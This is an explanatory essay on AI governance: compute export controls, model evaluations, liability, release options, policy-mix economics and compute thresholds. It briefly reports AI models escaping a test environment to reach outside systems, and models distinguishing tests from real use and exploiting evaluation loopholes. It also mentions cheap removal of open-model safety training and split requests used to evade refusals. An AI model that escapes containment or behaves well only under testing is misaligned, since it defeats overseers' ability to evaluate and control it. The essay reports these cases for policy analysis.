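# How compute controls, model evaluations, legal liability and release decisions work together in AI governance

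## The four instruments and who controls them

AI governance is the body of laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns ordinary products, such as hiring software or chatbots for teenagers. A narrower part concerns the most capable general-purpose models, which could help someone do serious damage because they can write software, find security flaws or explain laboratory methods. Governments, courts and companies have four main instruments for influencing these models. They can control the computing power that a model needs. They can test the model. They can place legal duties on the people who make and use it, and make them pay for harm. They can also decide who gets access, though the company that built the model usually makes that decision.

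These instruments act at different points in a model's life, which are easiest to see by following a hypothetical model from its chips to an injury it causes.

### From chip to harm

A company that wants to train a new model first needs chips, the specialised processors that carry out the vast number of additions and multiplications involved. Engineers call this computing power "compute" and count it in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Few firms can supply the hardware. According to LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, NVIDIA holds 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design, and TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips. ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that leading chip factories use.

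*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists that concentration as one of four properties that make compute governable. Large training sites are also easy to detect, because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. A seller can withhold a chip from a buyer, which is much harder to do with an algorithm. And anyone with access to the hardware can measure what it does. Governments control compute mainly through export controls, which require a government licence before an item or technology goes to foreign persons or countries. If the imagined company is in a restricted country, it may be unable to get the chips it needs for the project.

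Cloud providers also rent out access to chips in distant data centres, and they can cut a customer off immediately. LawAI contrasts this with chip restrictions, which take time to disrupt a business.

Training comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes a first phase in which developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months to process huge collections of text, images or audio. This adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The weights and the model's architecture together make up a working model, and anyone with a copy can run it. In a second phase, the developer refines the model with further examples and feedback, partly so that it refuses dangerous requests. Some laws also impose duties once training passes a set amount of compute.

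The company then tests the model. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures, such as refusal training and filters, that stop a released model from giving dangerous help. Testers might check whether the model can break into a practice network, whether it keeps to the task they set, and whether a persistent user can get past a refusal. The results inform the release decision, which is the choice of who may use the model, in what form and under what conditions.

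After release, a second firm builds the model into a product, and a customer uses that product to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital wants compensation, so a court must decide whether the developer, the second firm or the customer is liable. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it occurs, while an ex ante rule, such as a duty to test or to publish a safety plan, applies before any harm. Their effects overlap because, as LawAI points out, a firm that expects to pay for harm later has a reason to prevent it now.

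Events do not always follow this order, because a model can reach other people's computers without being released. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and reached outside systems, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*.

### The range of release options, and which of them a company can undo

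Developers can release a model in at least four ways, though people often describe the choice as "open" or "closed". The difference that matters most for governance is how much control the developer keeps afterwards.

| Release option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The company's own staff | Change it, restrict it or switch it off | Yes |
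| Trusted access | Vetted outside users only | Monitor use, repair safeguards, cut users off | Yes, for future use |
| Public access through the company's servers | Anyone who signs up, through an app or a programming interface | The same, across far more users | Yes, for future use |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the weights | Publish a better version and hope that people adopt it | No |

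The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes more levels of release. Some companies let customers retrain a hosted model without sharing the weights, and some publish training data and code along with the weights.

Trusted access has become a common first step for the strongest models. In September 2026, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon first to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It did so through Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which gives defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecoms firms a head start on attackers. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes a similar scheme in which applicants supply extra identification and explain their professional use, though the company concedes that this will not stop all misuse. Developers can also release one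 model in versions with different safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, according to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026), but Fable has additional safeguards in biology, cybersecurity and AI research.

In all these cases the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that the developer can therefore watch for abuse, limit how fast anyone uses the model, revoke accounts, update safeguards and withdraw the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all these powers over that copy, and the new holder can retrain it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, with less than $200 of compute.

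A company can release the weights of a closed model later, but it cannot take back weights it has already released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the subject. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which deters casual wrongdoers, but a motivated person can usually find another copy.

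Even the release of a hosted model is not fully reversible. A developer can cut off a user's access, but the user will still know about any software flaw the model has already found for them. Theft of the weights would also make a closed model almost like an open one, without any release decision. The *International AI Safety Report* reported no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, though it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

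Open release is irreversible, but that does not show that it is a mistake. Outsiders can audit open weights, hospitals can run them without sending patient data elsewhere, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt them. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese open-model developer Z.AI, add that the largest open models need so much compute to run and retrain that the danger lies mostly with well-resourced actors. Irreversibility is, however, a reason for staged deployment, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as widening access gradually and adjusting safeguards before making the model fully open. Developers are free to skip the stages, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight policy in several jurisdictions, found large disparities in developers' safety practices.

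### Who holds each instrument, and what it leaves open

A few chip makers and cloud companies control compute, along with the trade ministries that can tell them whom to supply. In the United States, that ministry is the Commerce Department, which acts through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its latest rule, from November 2026, extends chip controls to computing over a network. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set capacity to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also cover chips already in place if the data centre later starts serving such a customer. Trade officials worked with other parts of government on the rule, and BIS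 (2026) credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

The same rule removed a listed export control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. But export law still reaches beyond hardware. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order against foreign access led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

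Even a strict limit on compute doesn't regulate how a model behaves. LawAI counts chip controls among the bluntest measures available because the same chips are used for climate research and weapons design. These controls work only as long as dangerous abilities require a lot of compute.

Tests can supply the missing knowledge about behaviour, but developers run their own evaluations and mostly decide which outsiders can test their models. OpenAI, for example, gave the American and British government testing bodies access to its GPT-5.4-Cyber model. The American body, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*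 (2026). The federal process for testing models before release is voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had not made its terms public.

Outside checks may increase. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists commitments by six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026. But nobody has to act on an auditor's alarming result unless a law or contract requires it.

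Legislatures can write that law. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, by LawAI's count. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, which train the most capable models, to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a company that fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. This penalty enforces an ex ante rule, since a company can owe it even if nobody was hurt.

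Courts decide liability for actual harm. The parents of a sixteen-year-old have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. Another California law, AB 316, prevents defendants from escaping responsibility by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. But liability applies only after someone has been harmed. The plaintiff must then find a defendant within the court's jurisdiction and prove what caused the harm, and the defendant must be able to pay. These requirements are serious obstacles for a family suing a large company, and they may make liability unworkable for a catastrophe, since the damage could exceed what any company owns.

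The fourth instrument, the release decision, acts fastest, and developers control it almost entirely. This creates a conflict of interest, because the company that judges whether a model is safe to sell also earns money from selling it. Caution can serve the company's interests too. Xataka observes that restricted access protects a company's lead over rivals, and that outsiders cannot audit how companies choose trusted users. Governments sometimes intervene. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the Trump administration had approved. The company objected to the arrangement becoming permanent.

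A company also cannot keep an ability out of circulation for good by keeping its own model closed. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. Keeping a model closed may therefore give people months to repair software and prepare defences before open-weight models catch up.

These gaps are the basic argument for combining instruments. The amount of compute can indicate which models deserve testing, test results can inform release decisions, and a law can oblige a developer to act on those results. But a flawed company-run evaluation will mislead the regulator, the court and the release committee if they all rely on it.

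### Adversarial settings

In an adversarial setting, those affected by a measure learn how it works and change their behaviour to escape or exploit it. Nearly everyone who tries to govern advanced AI faces this problem, as customs officers do. Four kinds of actor matter, and they respond in different ways.

Compute controls are attractive against foreign states because these states have money and patience, and another country's courts can seldom reach them. Those targeted usually respond by finding another way to get chips or by needing fewer of them. BIS presents its November rule as a way to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. LawAI suggests that the efficient models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek may be partly an unintended result of such restrictions, because scarce chips gave researchers a reason to economise.

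Criminals mostly want to use a capable model and don't need to build one. They can lie about who they are, split a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces, or use open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that criminal groups already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. Lawsuits are little use against people nobody can identify, so preventing misuse depends on safeguards and on checks at the point of access.

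Competing firms, by contrast, have addresses, assets and reputations. They may still comply with the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, for instance by tuning a model to pass a required test without making it safer. Competition can also push them to spend less on safety than they would if their rivals also spent more. Some target each other's models. Xataka reports that OpenAI broke up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and attributed it partly to people linked to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

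According to the *International AI Safety Report*, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Whether this counts as strategy is debatable, but a model that behaves well only when tested gives a misleading result whatever the cause. Fines and lawsuits cannot directly affect the model's behavior, but they can give its developer a reason to examine it more closely.

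## Matching instruments to goals: the theory of policy mixes

None of the four instruments does everything governments want from AI policy, so they have reason to use several. They still have to work out how many they need, which agency should use which, and whether any two will interfere with each other. Economists faced the same questions in the 1950s and 1960s, when governments were trying to manage employment, prices and foreign payments with a few taxes and interest rates. The economists' answers apply only partly to AI.

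### How many instruments a government needs

In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen (1952) explained that a government making policy starts with the results it wants and works out how to set its instruments. For example, it might choose a level of employment and work out the tax rate needed to reach it, whereas an economist would normally take the tax rate as known and work out employment. In this theory, a target is a measurable result that a government wants an instrument to bring about.

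With two targets, y1 and y2, and two instruments, x1 and x2, the simplest version is a pair of linear equations:

y1 = a·x1 + b·x2 + u1

y2 = c·x1 + d·x2 + u2

The letters a to d measure how far each target moves when an instrument moves by one unit, while u1 and u2 stand for everything else that affects the targets. The government fills in the values it wants for y1 and y2 and solves for x1 and x2. If it has only one instrument, the setting that gets y1 right will get y2 wrong, except by luck. Tinbergen's rule generalises this: to reach n independent targets exactly, a government needs at least n independent instruments. (In matrix form, y = Ax + u, and the government can reach every combination of targets only if A has rank n, which is impossible with fewer than n columns.)

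The word "independent" matters because two instruments can act as one. Suppose that y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 + x2. The targets y1 and y2 are always equal, so no setting of the instruments x1 and x2 can make one target 3 and the other 4. Tobin (1990), in *On the theory of macroeconomic policy*, argued that governments trying to get both full employment and stable prices were in this position. Budgets and interest rates affected those two goals in nearly the same proportions, so they counted as one instrument. Similarly, in AI law, a duty to publish a safety plan and a duty to publish test results may amount to one instrument if both work only by informing the public.

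A government's policy is contradictory when it has too few instruments for its aims, and indeterminate when it has more than it needs, because many settings would then work. In the second case, Tinbergen advises specifying the aims more exactly, for instance by adding a limit on cost.

In Tinbergen's equations, every instrument can affect every target, so his rule differs from "one tool for each goal", as people often shorten it. Del Rio and Howlett (2013) point out in *Beyond the "Tinbergen Rule" in Policy Design* that Tinbergen expected complicated policies to use mixtures of tools, with supplementary ones to control the side effects of the main tool.

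The rule also rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that effects are linear, that the government knows how large they are, and that each target is a fixed number. It also assumes that one authority sets all the instruments, that it can set them at any level, and that the people it governs do not respond in ways that change the equations. If an instrument cannot go below some level (nobody can do less than zero testing), the settings that would meet every target may be impossible. The government must then find another instrument or give up a target.

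### Which agency should pursue which target

In most governments no single authority holds all the instruments. Mundell (1962), in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, studied a country with a fixed exchange rate that wants full employment without inflation and balanced international payments. It has two instruments, interest rates and the government's budget, and each affects both goals. That is enough instruments by Tinbergen's count, but the country can still fail if it pairs them with the wrong goals.

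Suppose the country has full employment but a payments deficit. It could raise taxes to cure the deficit, but this would threaten jobs. If it then cuts interest rates to protect jobs, investors move their money abroad, and the deficit ends up larger than at the start and grows with each round. If the country instead uses interest rates to deal with the deficit and the budget to deal with jobs, the deficit shrinks each round. Interest rates suit the foreign target because raising them attracts capital as well as restraining spending at home.

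Mundell's principle is to pair each policy with the objective it influences most. He measures influence by ratios, so a policy that is weaker than another on every objective can still be relatively better suited to one of them.

A small example shows the same thing for AI. All its numbers are illustrative. A testing body controls x1, the effort it puts into evaluating domestic models. An export office controls x2, the strictness of its chip controls. The first target, y1, is a score for how many dangerous abilities testers find before release. The second, y2, is a score for how far foreign rivals lag behind. The government wants both scores to be 3, and the effects are:

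y1 = x1 + 0.5·x2

y2 = 0.5·x1 + x2

The cross-effects of 0.5 have a plausible explanation. Chip controls lengthen the domestic lead, which reduces the pressure on developers to rush a release and gives testers more time. Tests show which abilities depend on large amounts of compute, so the export office can target its controls better.

The solution is x1 = x2 = 2. A single authority that knew the equations could set both instruments to 2 immediately, but two agencies that each watch only their own target have to search for the solution by adjusting in turn. If the testing body pursues y1 and the export office pursues y2, the testing body sets x1 = 3 − 0.5·x2 and the export office sets x2 = 3 − 0.5·x1. If the government swaps their targets, the testing body sets x1 = 6 − 2·x2 and the export office sets x2 = 6 − 2·x1. In the table, both instruments start at 1.9, close to the solution, and the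 testing body moves first in each round.

| Round | Testing (x1), matched | Chip controls (x2), matched | Testing (x1), swapped | Chip controls (x2), swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 1.98 | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 1.99 | 2.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5.20 | −4.40 |

Every move halves the distance from the solution under the matched assignment and doubles it under the swapped one. The distance shrinks if and only if the product of the two effects that the agencies rely on (1 × 1 when matched) exceeds the product of the two side effects (0.5 × 0.5). This conclusion doesn't depend on the agencies taking turns, as Mundell notes that his result also holds when the authorities move at the same time.

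Chip controls of −4.4 make no sense, so suppose the export office stops at zero. Testing then settles at 6, three times the level needed. Foreign rivals lag by the intended amount, but y1 is 6, double its target, and developers bear the cost of the extra testing. If both instruments had started at 2.1, the agencies would have ended with no testing and chip controls at 6. In both cases, each agency responds correctly to the target it is watching.

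Under the swap, a testing body would have to hold back foreign rivals and an export office would have to make domestic models safe. A 2024 proposal would have given an export office part of that second job. According to LawAI, BIS wanted cloud providers and their clients to report on frontier AI development, including the results of mandatory red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Collecting these results does not conflict with Mundell's principle, and it is useful if another body acts on them. Problems would arise if the export office tried to improve models' behaviour by tightening chip licences, which have little effect on that behaviour but large effects on many other things.

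A bad assignment of instruments to goals can also be hard to notice. In Mundell's model, both goals sometimes require the same policy moves, so either pairing looks sensible for a while. Similarly, when officials believe every AI control needs tightening, little prompts them to ask which control serves which goal.

### Why uncertainty favours several instruments

Under Tinbergen's rule, one instrument is enough for one target. But Brainard's *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967) showed that a government that does not know how strong its instruments are should generally use all of them, even for a single target.

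In another hypothetical example, a government wants to raise a safety score by 6. Each unit of its instrument raises the score by 1 on average, but the effect has a variance of 1, so a unit could easily do nothing or do twice as much. If the government uses x units, it falls short by 6 − x on average, and the total effect has a variance of x². The expected squared error is (6 − x)² + x². Using 6 units removes the average shortfall but leaves an expected squared error of 36, the same as doing nothing. The best choice is 3 units, which reduces it to 9 + 9 = 18.

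Suppose the government adds a second, independent instrument with the same average effect and the same variance. If it sets both at 2, the average shortfall is 2, which contributes 4 to the error, and each instrument's uncertainty adds another 4, for a total of 12. The government uses less of each instrument than before but more of the two combined, and gets closer to its target. A third such instrument would reduce the error to 9, and n of them would reduce it to 36/(n + 1), so each addition helps less than the last. Investors spread their money across different shares for the same reason, a comparison Tobin also draws.

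The gain from adding a second instrument depends on the two failing for different reasons. If their effects had a correlation of 0.5, the best achievable error would be about 15.4, and if they always rose and fell together, it would be 18, the same as with one instrument. This is a serious limitation for AI policy, where a release decision, a legal duty and an auditor's opinion may all depend on the same company-run evaluation.

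Brainard's model also supports restraint, since the best setting of the single instrument was 3 and not 6. Bahaj and Foulis (2016), in *Macroprudential policy under uncertainty*, warn against reading this as a general rule to do less when in doubt. In the basic model, only uncertainty about what the instrument does calls for caution. Uncertainty about the state of the world does not change the best setting, as long as the two kinds of uncertainty are unrelated. On this ground, a government has some reason to hold back if it is unsure what its own rule will do, but not if it is only unsure how dangerous AI models are.

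Even that reason for caution does not always hold. Bahaj and Foulis studied regulators who protect the financial system as a whole, using new and largely untested tools to pursue stability, a goal nobody can observe directly. AI regulators are in much the same position. Bahaj and Foulis find that stronger action can make sense when nobody can put a probability on the worst outcomes, or when a crisis would do far more harm than overly strict regulation, provided the tool works well enough on average. Regulators also learn what a tool does by using it, though other economists they cite found that the gains from deliberate experiments were often modest. These arguments concern how strongly to use one tool, so they don't weaken Brainard's case for using several, which is the stronger part of the result for AI.

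### Combinations that help, repeat or obstruct

Brainard's example adds up the effects of the instruments, but real instruments also change each other's effects. The best-known attempt to sort out how is *Smart Regulation* (1998), by the environmental law scholars Gunningham, Grabosky and Sinclair. In *Smart regulation* (2017), Gunningham and Sinclair restate the 1998 book's central advice, which is to prefer combinations of instruments that complement each other, but to use the smallest number that will do the job. They call the habit of using every available instrument "smorgasbordism". In *Designing Smart Regulation*, they give the reasons against it: firms can comply with only so many rules, enforcement uses up public money, and some instruments make others work worse.

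Del Rio and Howlett put these relationships on a scale. Suppose that each of two instruments has an effect of 1 when used alone. If their combined effect is 2, they complement each other fully, and if it is more than 2, there is synergy. A combined effect between 1 and 2 is a weak conflict. An effect below 1 is a strong conflict, because the government would do better using either instrument alone. If one instrument is wholly redundant, the combined effect is exactly 1.

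Compute thresholds and model evaluations complement each other. Governments cannot observe how dangerous a model will be before it is trained, so *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes using the amount of training compute as a stand-in. Training above the threshold triggers closer scrutiny and evaluations. The threshold does not change how a model behaves, but it narrows the vast number of models that testers would otherwise have to choose from. The paper also suggests supplying the latest chips only to participants in the scheme, which would give developers a reason to accept the tests. Safety rules and liability can also support each other.

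LawAI notes that New York's RAISE Act imposes much the same duties as California's SB 53, so the two laws are largely redundant. A developer that has written a safety framework for California probably makes its models little safer by publishing one for New York. *Smart Regulation* treats duplication mostly as waste, but *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the power of AI systems and their owners, recommends several overlapping measures so that no single one becomes a point of failure. The New York law is still useful as a backup, because it would remain if California repealed its law or stopped enforcing it. This backup works only against failures that don't affect both laws. Federal preemption, in which Congress displaces state AI laws altogether, could remove both at once.

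Chip export controls can conflict with compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the extra duties that follow. American export controls may already have pushed Chinese developers towards methods that need less compute. If those methods spread, models that would once have crossed the EU threshold will fall below it, and the American controls will have weakened the European rule. On del Rio and Howlett's scale this is probably a weak conflict, because the threshold would still cover the largest models. It is also uncertain how much of the effect comes from export controls, since every developer wants to save compute.

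Gunningham and Sinclair add that many combinations help in one setting and do harm in another. The result can depend on the order in which a government introduces the instruments. It can keep one in reserve and use it only if a milder one misses a stated benchmark, so that two instruments that would clash never operate together. The American nuclear industry, for example, set up a body after a near meltdown to raise safety standards through education, peer pressure and shaming. Some plants ignored it, and after five years of frustration the body turned to the government's nuclear regulator, which could close a plant. An AI industry code could work in a similar way if a regulator had the power to suspend a release.

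Gunningham and Sinclair reject this gradual approach when there is a serious risk of imminent catastrophic or irreversible damage, or when a regulator has only one chance to influence a decision. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model can meet both conditions, so a warning letter would come too late, though it might be appropriate for an overdue incident report. Evaluations also have to come before an open release to affect the decision, because afterwards they can only help defenders prepare.

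In practice, governments often arrive at a sequence by accident. Del Rio and Howlett describe "layering", in which legislators add new tools and aims to old ones until the whole is inconsistent. Howlett and other scholars of policy design therefore ask whether the tools are consistent, the goals are coherent and the tools fit the goals. *The purpose of policy portfolios* sets out these criteria. Governments have been reluctant to apply such advice. Gunningham and Sinclair concede that those claiming to practise smart regulation have mostly taken a "grab bag" of tools and avoided the tougher ones for fear of offending business.

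### What the theory can still do for AI policy

Tinbergen's equations begin with agreed numbers for the targets, which AI policy does not have. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) scores AI policies against five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. It leaves the weight of each goal to the policymaker because that choice is political. The goals can also conflict. LawAI observes that encouraging open-weight models spreads power but makes it harder to restrict malicious users. Tinbergen (1959) took the aims as given but admitted that they might be contradictory. Del Rio and Howlett conclude that his rule is of little use outside the simplest cases. When several goals, policies and governments are involved, as they are in AI, bargaining shapes the result as much as technical analysis does.

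The effects are no better known than the goals. According to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), AI security policy has increasingly defined the frontier by inputs, such as training compute and chip performance, instead of by what systems do in real use. A government can then show that it has restricted an input without knowing whether it has reduced any harm. Chip export controls have had more scrutiny than most instruments, yet *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* relays an assessment only that they have been "mostly successful", with documented evasion through third countries. This gives some indication of the direction of the effect, but it is too imprecise to put into an equation.

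The instruments' effects are not additive either. Suppose tests identify half of all dangerous models and the law stops 80 per cent of those identified. Together they stop 40 per cent of dangerous models, but without the tests the law would stop none. The effects also change when companies and adversaries learn how a control works.

These objections rule out calculating the best settings for AI policy. But a government can still use the theory more modestly, by listing its targets and instruments and roughly judging how much each instrument affects each target. The illustrative ratings below cover four possible targets.

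| Target | Compute controls | Model evaluations | Legal duties and liability | Release decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow a rival state's training of frontier models | Strong | Weak | Weak | Some, by keeping weights closed |
| Find dangerous abilities before release | Some, by showing which models to test | Strong | Some, by requiring tests | Weak |
| Compensate people whom AI has harmed | None | Some, as evidence | Strong | None |
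| Limit harm from weights already in circulation | Some, for models that need many chips | Weak | Weak against anonymous users | None |

The bottom row has no strong entry, so the four instruments leave that target largely unmet. A government that wants to meet it needs other measures, such as faster repair of software flaws or better early warning of attacks. LawAI recommends strengthening defences in this way where possible, partly because restrictions on attackers are hard to maintain.

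By the same reasoning, one large "AI law" is unlikely to be enough. Journalists have described both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 as landmark AI legislation, but the Colorado law addresses bias in automated decisions and the California law addresses catastrophic risks. LawAI worries that legislators will think they need to pass only one such bill. Tinbergen's rule gives them a reason to check whether a single measure can serve both purposes.

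Reading down a column shows which goal to assign to an instrument. Compute controls are rated strong only in the top row, so an export office should mainly target a rival's training capacity, and a proposal to make it responsible for the safety of domestic models deserves suspicion. People will dispute the ratings, and those with a favourite instrument may rate it generously, but they will at least have to say which entry they think is wrong and what evidence would change it.

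## Compute as a trigger for duties and as a resource to deny

Governments use compute both as a trigger for duties and as a resource to deny, and the two uses are easy to confuse. A regulator can require a developer to run tests and file reports once it trains a model with more than a set amount of compute, without limiting how large a model it may train. An export office can instead restrict access to compute so that a rival cannot train or run strong models, even if it is willing to test them. A trigger works only if someone can measure compute honestly, while denial requires keeping chips from people who would pay a great deal for them.

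### How to estimate training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the weights), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the developer trains the model on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

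Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but well below the 10^26 in President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has revoked.

For "sparse" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N in the formula should count only those parameters. The formula also leaves out the later refinement phase, which can use a lot of compute. These details can determine which side of the threshold a model falls on if it is close, but they matter little otherwise.

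A data-centre operator can reach a similar figure from the hardware, without seeing the model. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and that achieve 40 per cent of this in practice, together do 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would pass 10^25 FLOP after 29 days and finish a run of Llama's size after 110 days.

The developer would know this before training starts, because it has to choose N and D and budget for the chips. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, compares compute with other possible triggers. Test results are available only once a model exists, and effects on society appear only after release. Early notice matters for some duties, such as rules on handling training data, which a developer can hardly follow if it learns after release that they applied.

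Outside checks work only if someone carries them out. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law can fail when the firms it regulates decide for themselves whether it covers them, and they cite an earlier AI policy in New York as an example.

### The case for thresholds as a first filter

Compute can serve as a proxy for risk because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. In the standard defence of this approach, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute is the best available measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. They also argue that compute should not determine which precautions a developer must take, and that evaluations should inform that decision.

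A compute threshold also exempts most of the industry from the rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-2 from 2019. Only a few companies could afford a training run that large, and complying with the rules would cost them little compared with the training itself.

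Bommasani and colleagues consider four kinds of threshold, each with a different weakness.

| What the threshold measures | When the figure is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's size, such as its staff | Before training | Small firms can build powerful models, and large firms in other industries may only be trying AI out |
| The cost of the model, such as its training compute | Before training | It takes no account of who will use the model or how |
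| The model's abilities in tests | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| The model's reach, such as its number of users | After release | Developers of open models may not know it |

They advise against relying on ordinary measures of company size, because in early 2025 some of the most important developers, including DeepSeek and Anthropic, had fairly few employees. They find thresholds based on abilities or reach more promising, since these are closer to what a safety law is about, but not yet practical enough. They conclude that compute should never be the only criterion and may work best as an easy initial screen. Some commenters on their draft wanted them to reject compute thresholds more firmly, while others wanted a stronger defence, but all agreed that the thresholds have significant flaws.

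### Better algorithms and compute spent after training

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the amount needed halves every year. To match a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer would need 1.9 × 10^25 after one year and 0.95 × 10^25 after two. The second figure is below the EU threshold, although the model would be no less capable.

A fixed threshold also continues to cover older models after much more capable ones have appeared. GPT-4, for example, would still exceed 10^25 FLOP. Raising the threshold would exempt such models but also miss more of the efficient new ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. No single number corrects both errors, so a regulator has to decide which is worse. If the threshold leads only to tests, covering a model unnecessarily takes some of the developer's time and money, whereas missing a dangerous one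 could mean that nobody examines it. That is a reason to set the threshold fairly low and exempt developers from heavier duties if their models do well on the tests.

A more difficult objection is that training thresholds don't count the compute used for inference, the running of a model after training. A developer can improve a trained model's performance by letting it reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem many times and choosing the best answer. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token. For a model of Llama's size, 1,000 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, would take about 8 × 10^18 FLOP. The developer could run nearly five million problems this way before using as much compute as the training did.

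*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the American and European compute thresholds and a British code of practice and found that none attached any duty to inference. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that does more computation on each question. Developers can also stay under a threshold by retraining a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models or expanding an existing one. Training a model on a stronger model's answers makes the compute behind it even harder to count.

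Ansari rejects the claim that training compute determines capability at the frontier, but still recommends thresholds as a preliminary screen. The disagreement is therefore about what should accompany the screen. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 use technology already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Inference is also harder to monitor than training, because a training run is one long job for one customer, while inference consists of a very large number of small requests, many of them private.

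The most practical remedy is to give regulators a way to cover models that fall below the compute threshold. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the EU's AI Act lets the regulator also consider a model's test results, data and number of users, and a scientific panel can raise an alert about a model below the threshold. These powers would help with an efficient but dangerous model only if somebody had noticed it, so the panel needs information from outside the threshold system.

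### Chip export controls at the end of 2026

Denying compute has a longer history than using it to trigger duties. The United States introduced its main chip controls on China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. BIS described the aim as restricting China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. The controls cover chip-making equipment as well, because refusing to sell chips has little effect on a country that can make its own. According to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, the equipment controls have made it more expensive for China to mass-produce chips. Epoch AI adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented, so Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

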